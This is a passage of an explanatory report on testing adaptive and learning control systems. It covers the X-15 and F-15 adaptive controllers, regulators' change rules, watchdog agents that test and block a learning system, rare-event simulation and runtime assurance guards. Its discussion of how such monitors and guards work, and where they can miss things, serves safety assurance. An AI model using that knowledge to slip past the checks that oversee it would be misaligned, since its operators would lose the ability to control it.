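The bound weakens quickly when one decision leads to the next. If a task takes T decisions and each has an independent chance d of being different, the chance that at least one differs is

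1 − (1 − d)ᵀ

If each decision has a 1% chance of differing from the old version's, the chance of at least one different decision is about 10% over ten decisions and 63% over a hundred. After the first different decision, the new version may face situations that the old one never created. If a coding agent deletes a file that its predecessor would have kept, the old tests are weak evidence of how it will behave over the next fifty steps.

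The bound is probably useless from the start for a controller such as InnoCube's. Retraining is likely to change almost every wheel command slightly, so d would be close to 100% even if the satellite turned just as well as before. Engineers would then have to retest whole manoeuvres.

### The X-15 accident

Engineers have flown self-adjusting controllers for more than sixty years. The best-known warning comes from the X-15, an American rocket plane that climbed almost out of the atmosphere and glided back. Moving its tail surfaces had almost no effect in very thin air but a strong effect lower down, so fixed controller settings could not suit the whole flight equally well.

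One of the three aircraft therefore carried an adaptive system that changed its own gain, which is how far it moved the tail surfaces in response to a given rotation. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly and was designed to hold it there. The system did not learn from data, but its parameters changed in use, so it poses the same difficulty for testers as a learning system.

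NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 flights of the adaptive aircraft and found it better than the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. But the system's gain, which set how strongly it responded, often strayed from its intended value. Electrical noise and the pilot's commands could push the gain too low. During re-entry it could stay too high, because looseness in the mechanical linkage hid the small oscillations that should have made the system reduce it. The system could then command faster movements than the tail surfaces could make, and on two flights the pilot briefly lost control of roll.

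The last flight, on 15 November 1967, killed the pilot, Michael Adams. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the crash to an experiment in a wing-tip pod, which nobody had been required to test under flight conditions. A minute after launch, electrical arcing from the experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's systems. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and about three minutes later Adams reported a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. The aircraft came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up.

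In an older account, NASA attributed the break-up to the adaptive system. Barshi and colleagues agree that the system's oscillations produced the destructive loads, but they describe a longer chain of causes. They think ground controllers could very likely have saved the aircraft by aborting the mission when the first malfunctions appeared. Adams was also supposed to switch off the adaptive system when he changed to manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillations.

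*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The accident is weak evidence that adaptation makes systems behave in ways nobody could foresee, because engineers had recognised early in development that the control surfaces could not keep up with large commands at high gain. Barshi and colleagues also describe the system's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as known. Testing had revealed the weakness, but the aircraft continued to fly with it.

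### Neural networks that learned in flight

NASA later flew a controller that did learn. In 2006, three small neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, adjusted the controls of a heavily modified F-15 fighter. They received no information about what had gone wrong with the aircraft, only the error between its actual and desired response. Every 0.0125 seconds, the system updated each of a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output:

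change in weight = −G × (error × input + damping) × 0.0125

G sets how fast the system learns, and the damping term restrains how much the weight grows. The system ignored small errors to avoid adapting constantly.

Engineers simulated damage during real flights. In one set of tests, they altered the movement of the canards, the small wings near the front, to make the aircraft less stable. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports the phase margin, which is roughly how much extra lag the controls could tolerate before they made the aircraft oscillate:

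| Canard setting (more negative is less stable) | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 17° | 46° |

Learning clearly helped, but these margins apply to a controller that existed only briefly. To calculate them, Bosworth fixed the weights at their average during a test manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre at the −1.5 setting, the weights kept changing and one reached its permitted limit. The aircraft then followed the desired response more closely, but with less margin against fast oscillations, which could eventually have made its structure vibrate. The learning rule did not measure stability margin, so the system would not respond to a shrinking margin until oscillations began.

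Results were worse when the engineers froze half of the horizontal tail. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues had two pilots rate the aircraft's handling on a scale where lower is better. In one task, each pilot kept a gunsight on a turning target aircraft. With that half of the tail frozen in its normal position, learning improved the first pilot's rating for bringing the sight onto the target from 5 to 3. With it frozen two degrees away from its normal position, the second pilot's rating for holding the sight steady in pitch worsened from 2.5 to 6.

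The ratings were also unstable. In another task, the first pilot noticed a clear improvement after about 30 seconds, when the weights had changed, and the second pilot revised one score while he was still flying. Burken, Hanson and colleagues conclude in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the system gave little or no improvement when control surfaces failed and was prone to pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other.

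NASA limited the size of the weights, which also makes such a system easier to test. The pitch network had seven weights. Setting each to its lowest, middle or highest permitted value gives 3⁷, or 2,187, fixed controllers, and a simulator could check them all. Even if every one were stable, the aircraft might become unstable as the weights changed, so engineers would also have to simulate the learning. A large language model has billions of weights, too many to check this way.

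### Rules for changes after approval

Regulators can avoid much of this difficulty by forbidding learning in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took this approach in its machine-learning guidance of March 2024, which covers only models that are frozen when the agency approves them. Manufacturers still have to plan how to collect data in service to check that the safety assessment holds. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI that build on this work.

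The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A change that follows the approved plan does not need a new application.

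For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on scans from new hospitals if each new version still detects at least 90% of strokes in a separate test set. The plan would not cover using the software to look for tumours, because that would be a new purpose. The FDA's guidance also covers automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals, as long as the plan specifies them.

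EASA's approach keeps the approved model identical to the tested one, but its guidance doesn't cover a controller like the F-15's. The FDA's approach allows the system to change and relies on a new test each time, so it depends on how reliable that test is. If a company tests 50 inadequate retrained versions, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. Manufacturers therefore need fresh test data as well as a fixed pass mark.

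### Testing that never stops

A learning system that keeps changing needs continual testing. NASA's 2021 ethics framework calls for audits throughout operation. *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems* (Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley, 2018) proposes that other AI agents, called watchdogs, do the testing.

The idea for the watchdog comes from tests of animal behaviour. Researchers cannot list everything a dog might do, so they expose it to standard situations and compare its reactions with those of other dogs. A watchdog would likewise invent situations, present them to the learning system and intercept its responses before they affected the real world. It would use the responses to map which behaviour is acceptable, and update the map as the system learns. The updated map might show that the system had gained a useful skill, lost an old one or begun to break a rule.

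The watchdog would also check the system's real decisions and block any that broke a firm limit, such as a maximum speed near a school. It would only have to recognise an unacceptable decision, not find the best one. A "shepherd" agent would direct many watchdogs to different parts of the system's behaviour.

The power to block matters because tests take time to reveal a change. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and its failure rate rises to 1%. A watchdog that runs 300 random tests a day has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure on the first day, but the system will make about 1,000 bad decisions that day.

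Abbass and colleagues describe several unsolved problems. A watchdog needs time to learn how a new system behaves, and in the meantime it has to restrict the system heavily or test it intensively. It may miss a series of steps that are harmless individually but do damage together, because the number of possible combinations grows too fast to check. Human supervisors might help, but they are much slower than the machines.

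Tests can also affect a system that learns from everything it encounters. An agent that saves notes might save the watchdog's invented situations and act on them later. Testing a copy would avoid this, but the watchdog would then need access to the system's memory, and Abbass and colleagues want it to work without seeing inside the system. If the watchdog also learns, somebody has to keep testing it too. The proposed solution is to make such watchdogs adapt very slowly and base their decisions on rules that people can read.

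The paper presents a design but no experiment, and leaves the details of the shepherd for later. Parts of the idea have since appeared separately, in the shadow decisions that Porter and colleagues proposed and in OpenAI's deployment simulation. But in both, the software is frozen during the test, so neither shows that watchdogs could keep up with a system that is still learning.

### Simulating the learner's future

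Developers might instead try to predict how learning will change the system by simulating the learning process itself. They would give many copies of the system different but plausible experiences and record how each one changes.

Testing a learning system in simulation is most practical when its learning rule is simple and its environment is well understood. NASA's Space Launch System, a rocket for missions to the Moon, has an adaptive controller that borrows from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. Engineers assessed the controller by running many randomised simulations and analysing its stability mathematically. A rocket's ascent lasts minutes and the controller can only adjust how strongly it responds, so the simulations can cover much of what it might do.

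An agent with a growing memory can end up behaving in many more ways. Suppose an agent resolves each complaint with a refund or a replacement, and its memory starts with one example of each. For every new complaint, it picks a past case at random, repeats what it did then and saves the new case. The share of refunds eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, because early choices reinforce themselves.

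A simulation of 10,000 such agents would reproduce this spread. About 1,000 of them would end up giving refunds more than 90% of the time. The developer would learn that some shops will probably get a very generous agent, but not which shops.

Forecasts improve when they start from an agent's actual memory. If one shop's agent has handled 100 complaints and given 80 refunds, new simulations from that point would predict a long-run refund rate of about 79%, with a 95% range of roughly 71% to 87%. The developer would therefore do better to make frequent short forecasts than a single long one.

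Even a short forecast relies on simulated experience, and errors in that experience can build up. If the real failure rate grows by 10% with each update while the simulated rate stays level, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.6 after ten updates. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers tend to be more cooperative than real ones, so an agent that learned from them might acquire habits that fail with real customers. People also adapt to the system. One F-15 pilot noticed that the aircraft became more predictable with practice, even with the network's learning switched off, so a simulation would have to include the pilot's learning too.

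Cost also limits simulation. Simulating 10,000 growing memories may be affordable because the underlying model stays the same, but retraining a large model 10,000 times would not be.

Developers can check the method against the past. They could take an agent's memory from January, simulate its next six months and compare the results with the real agent in July. One agent has only one real outcome, which is too little to check a predicted spread, but the 1,000 shops provide 1,000 outcomes. If the simulation predicts that a tenth of the agents will give refunds more than 90% of the time and a third of them do, the developer knows that the simulated learning is wrong. Engineers can't make this check for a spacecraft with a single adaptive controller, so they would have more reason to limit how far the controller can change.

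## Situations nobody thought to simulate

Simulated tests cover only the situations that the simulator can produce, however many times developers run them. Testers can handle a rare but known situation by simulating it as often as they like. When nobody has foreseen a situation, testers can at best estimate how often something new will turn up, and they need records of real use to do so.

### Known and unknown hazards

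The international standard ISO 21448 covers road vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. For example, a working radar may miss a plank lying in the road. The standard classifies scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*). Testing can reveal an unknown hazard, which engineers can then try to make safe.

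*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the procedure, which starts with manufacturers setting the level of risk they will accept. They then look for weaknesses in the system and for the conditions that turn a weakness into a hazard. They test the known hazardous scenarios, explore for unknown ones, and modify the system if the risk is too high at any stage. At the end, the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario has to be "sufficiently small". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

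Hazards that engineers fail to anticipate can be common, while a rare event they know about, such as a total solar eclipse, is easy to add to a simulator. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless-car safety for about 30 years, describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, such as raincoats. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction sites. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however ordinary it seems to people.

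An unforeseen situation may also consist entirely of familiar things. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. A car should stop for both. It can drive on once the pedestrian has let go and crossed, but it must wait for the worker to turn the sign round.

Simulation can find some hazards of this kind. A simulator with 200 kinds of object can produce about 1.3 million combinations of three, and some of them will surprise its builders. But someone still has to specify what the car should do in each. If the test only checks for collisions, a car that drives off while the worker is still holding up the stop sign will pass.

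The simulator also has to contain the object that makes the situation dangerous. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog standing on its hind legs in the middle of the road. He slowed down because this looked odd, and later confirmed that the dog was straining against a cable leash he couldn't see. In a simulator with people and dogs but no leashes, a car could safely drive between the person and the dog.

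Sometimes a simulator includes the effect of an event even though nobody foresaw the cause. InnoCube's network, for example, still worked without one set of electromagnets because its training conditions already covered an error of that size. Varying the simulated conditions widely can therefore protect against some unforeseen events, but only if their effects fall within the range the engineers chose.

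### Simulating rare events more often than they happen

For hazards that are rare but known, the main difficulty in testing is wasted effort. In *Why Rare Failures Matter for the Assurance of Embodied AI*, DNV, an industrial safety assurance company, gives the example of one car following another. Nothing serious happens at most distances and speeds, but near the limit of safe driving, a sudden stop by the car in front causes a crash. Random tests that match ordinary traffic may spend almost all their runs on the safe cases.

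Importance sampling avoids this by simulating the dangerous cases more often than they occur, then giving each one less weight in the result. The weight of a run is

w = frequency of the situation in real traffic / frequency in the simulation

and the estimated crash rate is

(sum of the weights of all runs that end in a crash) / (number of runs)

Suppose another car cuts in harshly once in every 100,000 encounters with other vehicles, and testers simulate such a cut-in once in every 10. In 10,000 runs they get 1,000 cut-ins, of which 50 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001, so the estimate is

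(50 × 0.0001) / 10,000 = 0.0000005

or five crashes per 10 million encounters. With 50 crashes, the standard error is about 14% of the estimate. If testers had simulated cut-ins only as often as they really occur, 10,000 runs would probably have included none at all, and they would have needed about 100 million runs to see 50 crashes.

This estimate covers only crashes caused by harsh cut-ins. The other 9,000 runs contained no crashes, but by the same rule that gave the mileage for road deaths, that only shows that ordinary encounters cause fewer than about 3,300 crashes per 10 million. To measure the whole risk, testers would have to do the same for every other dangerous situation, so they would need to know what those situations are.

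The result also depends on the real frequency of cut-ins. If they are three times as common as the testers assumed, the risk is 15 crashes per 10 million encounters instead of five. More simulated runs would not reveal the mistake, because the frequency comes from outside the simulation. Measuring that frequency to within 20% would require observing about 96 real cut-ins, which would take about 9.6 million real encounters.

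The simulated cut-ins also need the right mix of speeds and distances. Harsh cut-ins come from extreme human driving, where the rule-based traffic models that Rahmani and colleagues describe are probably least reliable.

In practice the speedup is usually smaller than in this example, because testers don't know beforehand which conditions cause crashes. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used an adaptive form of importance sampling, which simulates dangerous conditions more often as it finds them. They tested an entire driving system, including its learned perception, and made the evaluation 2 to 20 times faster than random simulation. The accident rate they estimated also depended on an assumed model of normal traffic.

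### Searching for the likeliest failure

Sometimes engineers want to know how a system might fail before they try to measure how often it does. They could search for any failure, but they would learn little from many of the results. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment and cause a collision that nobody could avoid. Their method therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

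maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E

where s is the state of the simulation at each step, a is a disturbance such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's movement, and E is the set of failures.

The search is a form of reinforcement learning. The search program receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for ending without one, and the penalty is larger the further it was from causing a failure. At each step it also receives the logarithm of that step's probability, which is more negative for less likely steps. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the path to failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one. The method does not need access to the internals of the system under test, so engineers can use it on a neural network they cannot explain.

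Lee and colleagues used this search method on a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. They took 100 starting positions from a statistical model of American air traffic and let the search control the random part of the pilots' flying. In 18 of the 100 encounters, it found a near mid-air collision, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

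Several of these failures depended on the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The climb began from below the other aircraft, and the two came dangerously close. Such a case helps designers by showing a specific weakness in the timing. Other failures were less useful, such as those in which a pilot first did the opposite of what the system advised.

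The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search found a route to failure, not an estimate of risk. Lee and colleagues also quote results from about 6 million simulated encounters based on the same traffic model, which measured how often near-collisions happened. Another version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 0.017% in those simulations, roughly a thousand times lower than 18%. The 82 searches that found no failure do not show that those encounters were safe, since Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether no route existed or the search missed it.

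A search can also find many failures of only a few types. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the method tends to produce unavoidable collisions and repeat the same types of failure. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a larger and more varied set of failures. Engineers still could not tell from that set how many types remained undiscovered.

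Lee and colleagues also adapted the search to compare two versions of a system. It runs both in parallel and receives its highest reward when one fails and the other doesn't. A developer who has retrained a controller could use this to look for new weaknesses without sorting through the failures the old version already had.

### Scenarios written by language models

A search can only adjust the disturbances that engineers have given it. Language models are trained on text about floods, parades and escaped cattle, so developers hope the models can suggest situations that an engineer would not.

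Hodge and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea on a simulated robot in a round arena. The robot had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote the layouts and another criticised them. If the robot did badly in a layout, the program prompted for similar ones, and otherwise for something different. The researchers compared 512 of these scenarios with 512 from each of two random generators, and ran every scenario 50 times.

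The language models' scenarios caused more failures and collisions than the random ones. They showed that the robot often got stuck in dense clusters of obstacles near its starting point. It had no rear-facing sensor and had not learned to recognise when it was boxed in, so it either kept trying until time ran out or pushed an obstacle aside.

The language model's scenarios covered less of the arena than the random ones. They usually had the maximum number of tiles and obstacles, and the obstacles tended to lie along eight main directions. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods, since a random generator reaches parts of the arena that the language model's scenarios miss. They also say that their framework has no absolute measure of coverage.

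The hazards found were new to the engineers but consisted only of tiles and fixed obstacles. The simulator could not have represented a wet floor, even if the language model had generated one. A richer simulator would represent more hazards but still not all of them, and each addition would need its own evidence of realism.

*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar process for drones. For example, if a drone loses sight of a missing person when wind gusts coincide with poor satellite navigation, a language model would suggest follow-up tests with stronger gusts or an earlier loss of signal. Developers would review its proposed scenarios and explanations, because the model may misread a scenario or invent a cause for the failure. The work is at an early stage and includes no test results. Koopman expects generative AI to help with some combinations of familiar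 things, but because it is statistical, he doubts it will be enough.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

Testers cannot list the situations they have failed to imagine, but they can estimate how often they will meet one. The method is called Good–Turing estimation, after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. According to *STADS* (2018), Good wrote that Turing developed it while breaking the German Enigma code during the Second World War. The formula is

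chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of encounters so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If a fleet records 10,000 real encounters and 40 kinds appeared only once, the chance is 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%. The cars should expect something new about once in every 250 encounters.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one of the 10,000 encounters at random. There is a 0.4% chance that it is one of the 40, in which case the other 9,999 include none of its kind. The next real encounter has almost the same chance of being a new kind, provided that it comes from the same mix of traffic.

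The estimate does not measure how dangerous the new encounters will be, and it depends on how engineers divide encounters into kinds. If they treat all pedestrians as one kind, few kinds will appear only once and the estimate will be low. If they record each pedestrian's clothing, posture and luggage separately, almost every encounter will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. The kinds need to match differences in how the system behaves, and for a neural network those differences are hard to know in advance.

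One example of a situation may also be too little to show that a system can handle it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to estimate how often a system will encounter kinds of situations that its data don't cover well enough, including some that appear in those data. A developer could use this estimate to decide where to collect more data or when the system should decline to answer.

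Software testers already use the basic formula with randomly generated inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared, the formula gives an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input will expose one. But *STADS* notes that the bound covers only errors within the input generator's search space.

The same limit applies to simulated encounters. Suppose a traffic simulator can produce 500 kinds of encounter, all about equally often. After 10 million runs, each kind will have appeared about 20,000 times and none exactly once, so the formula gives zero. That is correct for the simulator, which will produce nothing new, but it isn't evidence about real roads. If the simulator has no loose mattresses, for example, the estimate stays at zero however often mattresses fall off real trucks. Testers therefore have to apply the formula to real encounters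 from the places where the cars will drive.

Real records can also supply situations that no tester would have invented, which is one advantage of testing a language model on recorded conversations, as deployment simulation does. But a sample may still be too small to include a very rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears in a sample of 1 million is

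1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs on average once in 10 million conversations, testers would need to run about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce the failure about ten times a day.

### The heavy tail

Developers of driverless cars often hope to deal with surprises by driving the cars and fixing the failures they find. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) uses two imaginary cases to show why this may fail. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise about once every million miles, and its developers test it for 1 billion miles.

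| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds seen in 1 billion miles | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

If there are few kinds of surprise, each appears about ten times during the test, and the developers can fix nearly all of them. If there are many kinds, the developers see about 1,000 surprises, almost all different. Fixing every one removes only 1% of the problem, so the car is hardly safer after a billion miles of testing than before. A distribution has a heavy tail when a huge number of rare events adds up to a large share of the total.

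Simulation does not solve this, because the developers could simulate thousands of variations of the 1,000 surprises they have seen and would still miss the other 99,000. Koopman notes that simulation is highly scalable but "only tests things you have thought of". *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that with a heavy tail, it may cost too much to discover enough of the unknown hazards for high confidence, even if the car handles every known hazard well.

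The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that the tail is heavy, and Koopman himself puts a question mark after the phrase in his slides. Developers can check this by counting repeats. After 100 million miles, each car would have met about 100 surprises. If there were only 100 kinds of surprise, about 37 of these would be of a kind the car had met only once, and if there were 100,000 kinds, practically all of them would be. The Good–Turing formula uses that share to estimate the chance that the next surprise is new, which would be about 37% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second.

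The other assumption is that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. A learning system may generalise, so training it on one overturned truck might help with others. If each of the 1,000 repairs fixed 50 related kinds, the repairs would remove half of the 100,000 kinds and double the distance between surprises. But retraining does not always fix even the problem it targets. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report that a school district had tried and failed to help Waymo train its driverless taxis to stop for school buses.

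The best reply to Koopman's argument is that developers only have to show that the hazards they have missed are rare enough. They can measure how often surprises occur without knowing what the next one will be. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) compares this with the long-established software engineering practice of using the rate of new faults to help predict how many remain. If surprises are infrequent now, they will probably stay so in the near future, provided that someone is really looking for them. About 30 million real miles without a surprise would show with 95% confidence that surprises occur less than once in 10 million miles.

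Koopman accepts much of this reply. He says the question was always whether developers could catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk tolerable. He thinks robotaxis are easily a decade away from that, if they can reach it at all. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argues that cars will need to detect surprises so that they can stay safe in situations they weren't trained for.

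Counting surprises gives developers a useful warning well before there are enough deaths to measure a death rate, but it does not give them that rate. To estimate it, they would need to know what fraction of surprises are fatal, which could change when the cars move to faster roads. The count also has to come from real driving, so the reply supports staged release with close monitoring more than it supports simulation.

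Monitoring can reduce the risk as well as measure it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest that developers could respond to unusual situations and near misses before a similar one causes a serious accident. This works best when surprises come one at a time, but Koopman and colleagues warn that one event might trigger many edge cases at once. A power cut could put hundreds of cars in the same unfamiliar situation within minutes, leaving developers no time to learn from the first near miss.

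## Testing and operating a system beyond its design envelope

Because nobody can foresee every situation, developers should expect a system to leave its design envelope at some point. Before release, they can find out where it starts to fail and what happens when it does. During operation, a simpler mechanism can monitor it and take over in time to prevent harm.

### Two ways to leave the envelope

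A system may face conditions outside its design envelope. A driverless car designed for rain may meet ice, or a satellite may tumble faster than it ever did in its controller's training. A system's own behaviour can also leave the envelope, even in ordinary surroundings. The robotic fish that Maloney and colleagues trained in simulation was in the water it was designed for, but it learned a flutter outside the range the team had checked.

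The two cases need different safeguards. A program that looks for unfamiliar input might detect the ice, but it could easily miss the flutter, because nothing in the fish's surroundings had changed. A limit on the system's actions, such as a maximum stroke frequency, stops the flutter whatever its cause. But a fixed limit may be wrong when conditions change, since a speed that is safe on a wet road can be far too fast on ice. Developers therefore need to monitor both the operating conditions and the system's behaviour.

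### Mapping the boundary

If engineers know where a system starts to fail, they can judge whether real use is likely to take it there. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes DeepJanus, a program that finds where failures begin by searching for pairs of very similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other.

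They tried it on a simulated car whose neural network steers from camera images. The search starts from 12 roads that the car can already drive. The program copies a road, moves one of the points that define its shape, and simulates the car on both versions. For each road it calculates

margin = half the lane width − the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre

The margin is negative if the car left its lane. When one road in a pair has a positive margin and the other a negative one, the boundary lies between them. The search also favours pairs whose roads are nearly identical, and it favours pairs unlike those it has already found so that the results spread along the boundary.

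Riccio and Tonella compared two cars with the same network design. One had trained on 30 varied roads and the other on a single wavy road. They counted a road as realistic if it met American highway guidelines, which at the cars' speed of 15 miles per hour require every curve to have a radius of at least 47 feet (about 14 metres). These are the roads at the boundary on which each car failed:

| | Realistic roads | Unrealistic roads |
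|---|---|---|
| Well-trained car | 1 | 141 |
| Poorly trained car | 56 | 173 |

Almost all the roads where the well-trained car began to fail had bends tighter than highway engineers are supposed to build. The one realistic road had a tightest curve only about 11 centimetres above the minimum radius. For the poorly trained car, about a quarter of the failures at the boundary were on roads it might really meet.

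The contrast was weaker in a second experiment, on two networks that classify handwritten digits. One was 99.1% accurate on a standard test and the other 84.3%. People could still read 69 of the 90 digits that the better network misclassified at its boundary, compared with 82 of 90 for the worse one, though they were less confident about the better network's digits. A system with high average accuracy can therefore still fail on reasonable inputs.

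The road experiment varied only the shape of the road. Every road had two lanes, grass on both sides and clear weather, so the map does not cover fog or traffic. A real car that responds more slowly than the simulated one might also leave its lane on gentler curves. Testers could check this by driving some of the boundary pairs on a track. These pairs suit paired tests because a small simulator error is most likely to change the result near the boundary.

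Searches like this can use a lot of computing time. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that even a search guided towards critical regions uses much of that time on runs that don't fail. It proposes forecasting the car's motion to calculate a risk score, which testers can use to focus the search.

### Testing how a system fails

Testers can also push a system past its limits deliberately. In fault injection, they break something during a test, for example by freezing a sensor reading, delaying commands or switching off a motor. NASA's engineers did this in flight by freezing half of the F-15's tail. Injecting a fault in a simulator takes almost no effort. Engineers could make InnoCube's simulated wheels ignore commands for 10, 20 and then 40 seconds, which is about twice the longest delay seen in orbit.

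The original pass mark is of little use in these tests, because nobody expects a satellite with a dead wheel to point accurately. The more useful result is how the system fails. Suppose testers run two controllers through the same 100 faults:

| Outcome | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 60 | 75 |
| Abandons the task but stays under control | 38 | 10 |
| Loses control | 2 | 15 |

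Controller B completes more tasks, but controller A is probably the better choice for a spacecraft that nobody can repair. Testers can also record how long the system takes to recover after the fault ends.

Testers still can't conclude much about faults they haven't tried. Porter and colleagues warn that when a system is a black box, testers can't infer from their tests what will happen in untested scenarios.

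### How runtime assurance works

During operation, runtime assurance places a simple guard between the learned controller and the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), explains how such guards work.

A monitor measures the machine's state and reads the learned controller's proposed command. A switching rule then checks whether a trusted fallback could still keep the machine within its limits after that command. If so, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, the fallback takes over. Depending on the design, the fallback returns control as soon as the machine is safe or keeps it until some further condition holds.

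Consider a robot moving at 2 metres per second towards an obstacle. Its fallback is to brake at 1 metre per second squared, and half a second passes before the brakes respond. The distance it needs to stop is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 3 metres

The guard therefore has to act before the robot comes within 3 metres of the obstacle. If the guard checks the distance ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the threshold should be at least 3.2 metres.

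At 2.5 metres the robot has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues therefore distinguish between states in which a machine is within its limits and the smaller set from which the fallback can keep it there. The guard has to keep the robot inside the smaller set.

A guard can also adjust a command without replacing it. With 1.5 metres of free space, the robot can stop in time if it is moving at about 1.3 metres per second or less, so the guard could cap its speed at that value. The robot could then keep moving towards a table and slow down gradually, whereas a guard that switched to the fallback would make the robot brake at full force until it stopped.

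For an aircraft near mountains, the safe states are too complicated to describe with a formula like this. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position and check whether the aircraft would clear the ground. It repeats this calculation throughout the flight, so simulation becomes part of the safety mechanism as well as a way to test it. The simulation only has to cover the fallback manoeuvre, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

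American F-16 fighters carry Auto GCAS, a system designed to keep them from hitting the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

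This is strong evidence that a guard can work in real emergencies. But both counts come from organisations that promote the system, and neither shows how often it intervened unnecessarily. The guard's job was also unusually well defined, because the position of the ground is known in advance and the fallback manoeuvre is nearly always the same.

### Changing the controller but not the guard

The F-16's guard was designed around a human pilot, and nobody had to model the pilot's brain to build it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, engineers don't have to re-verify a guard whenever they change the controller behind it. This is a major advantage for systems that keep learning, because an update can weaken the evidence from earlier tests. Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft that train on board to rely heavily on guards and monitoring.

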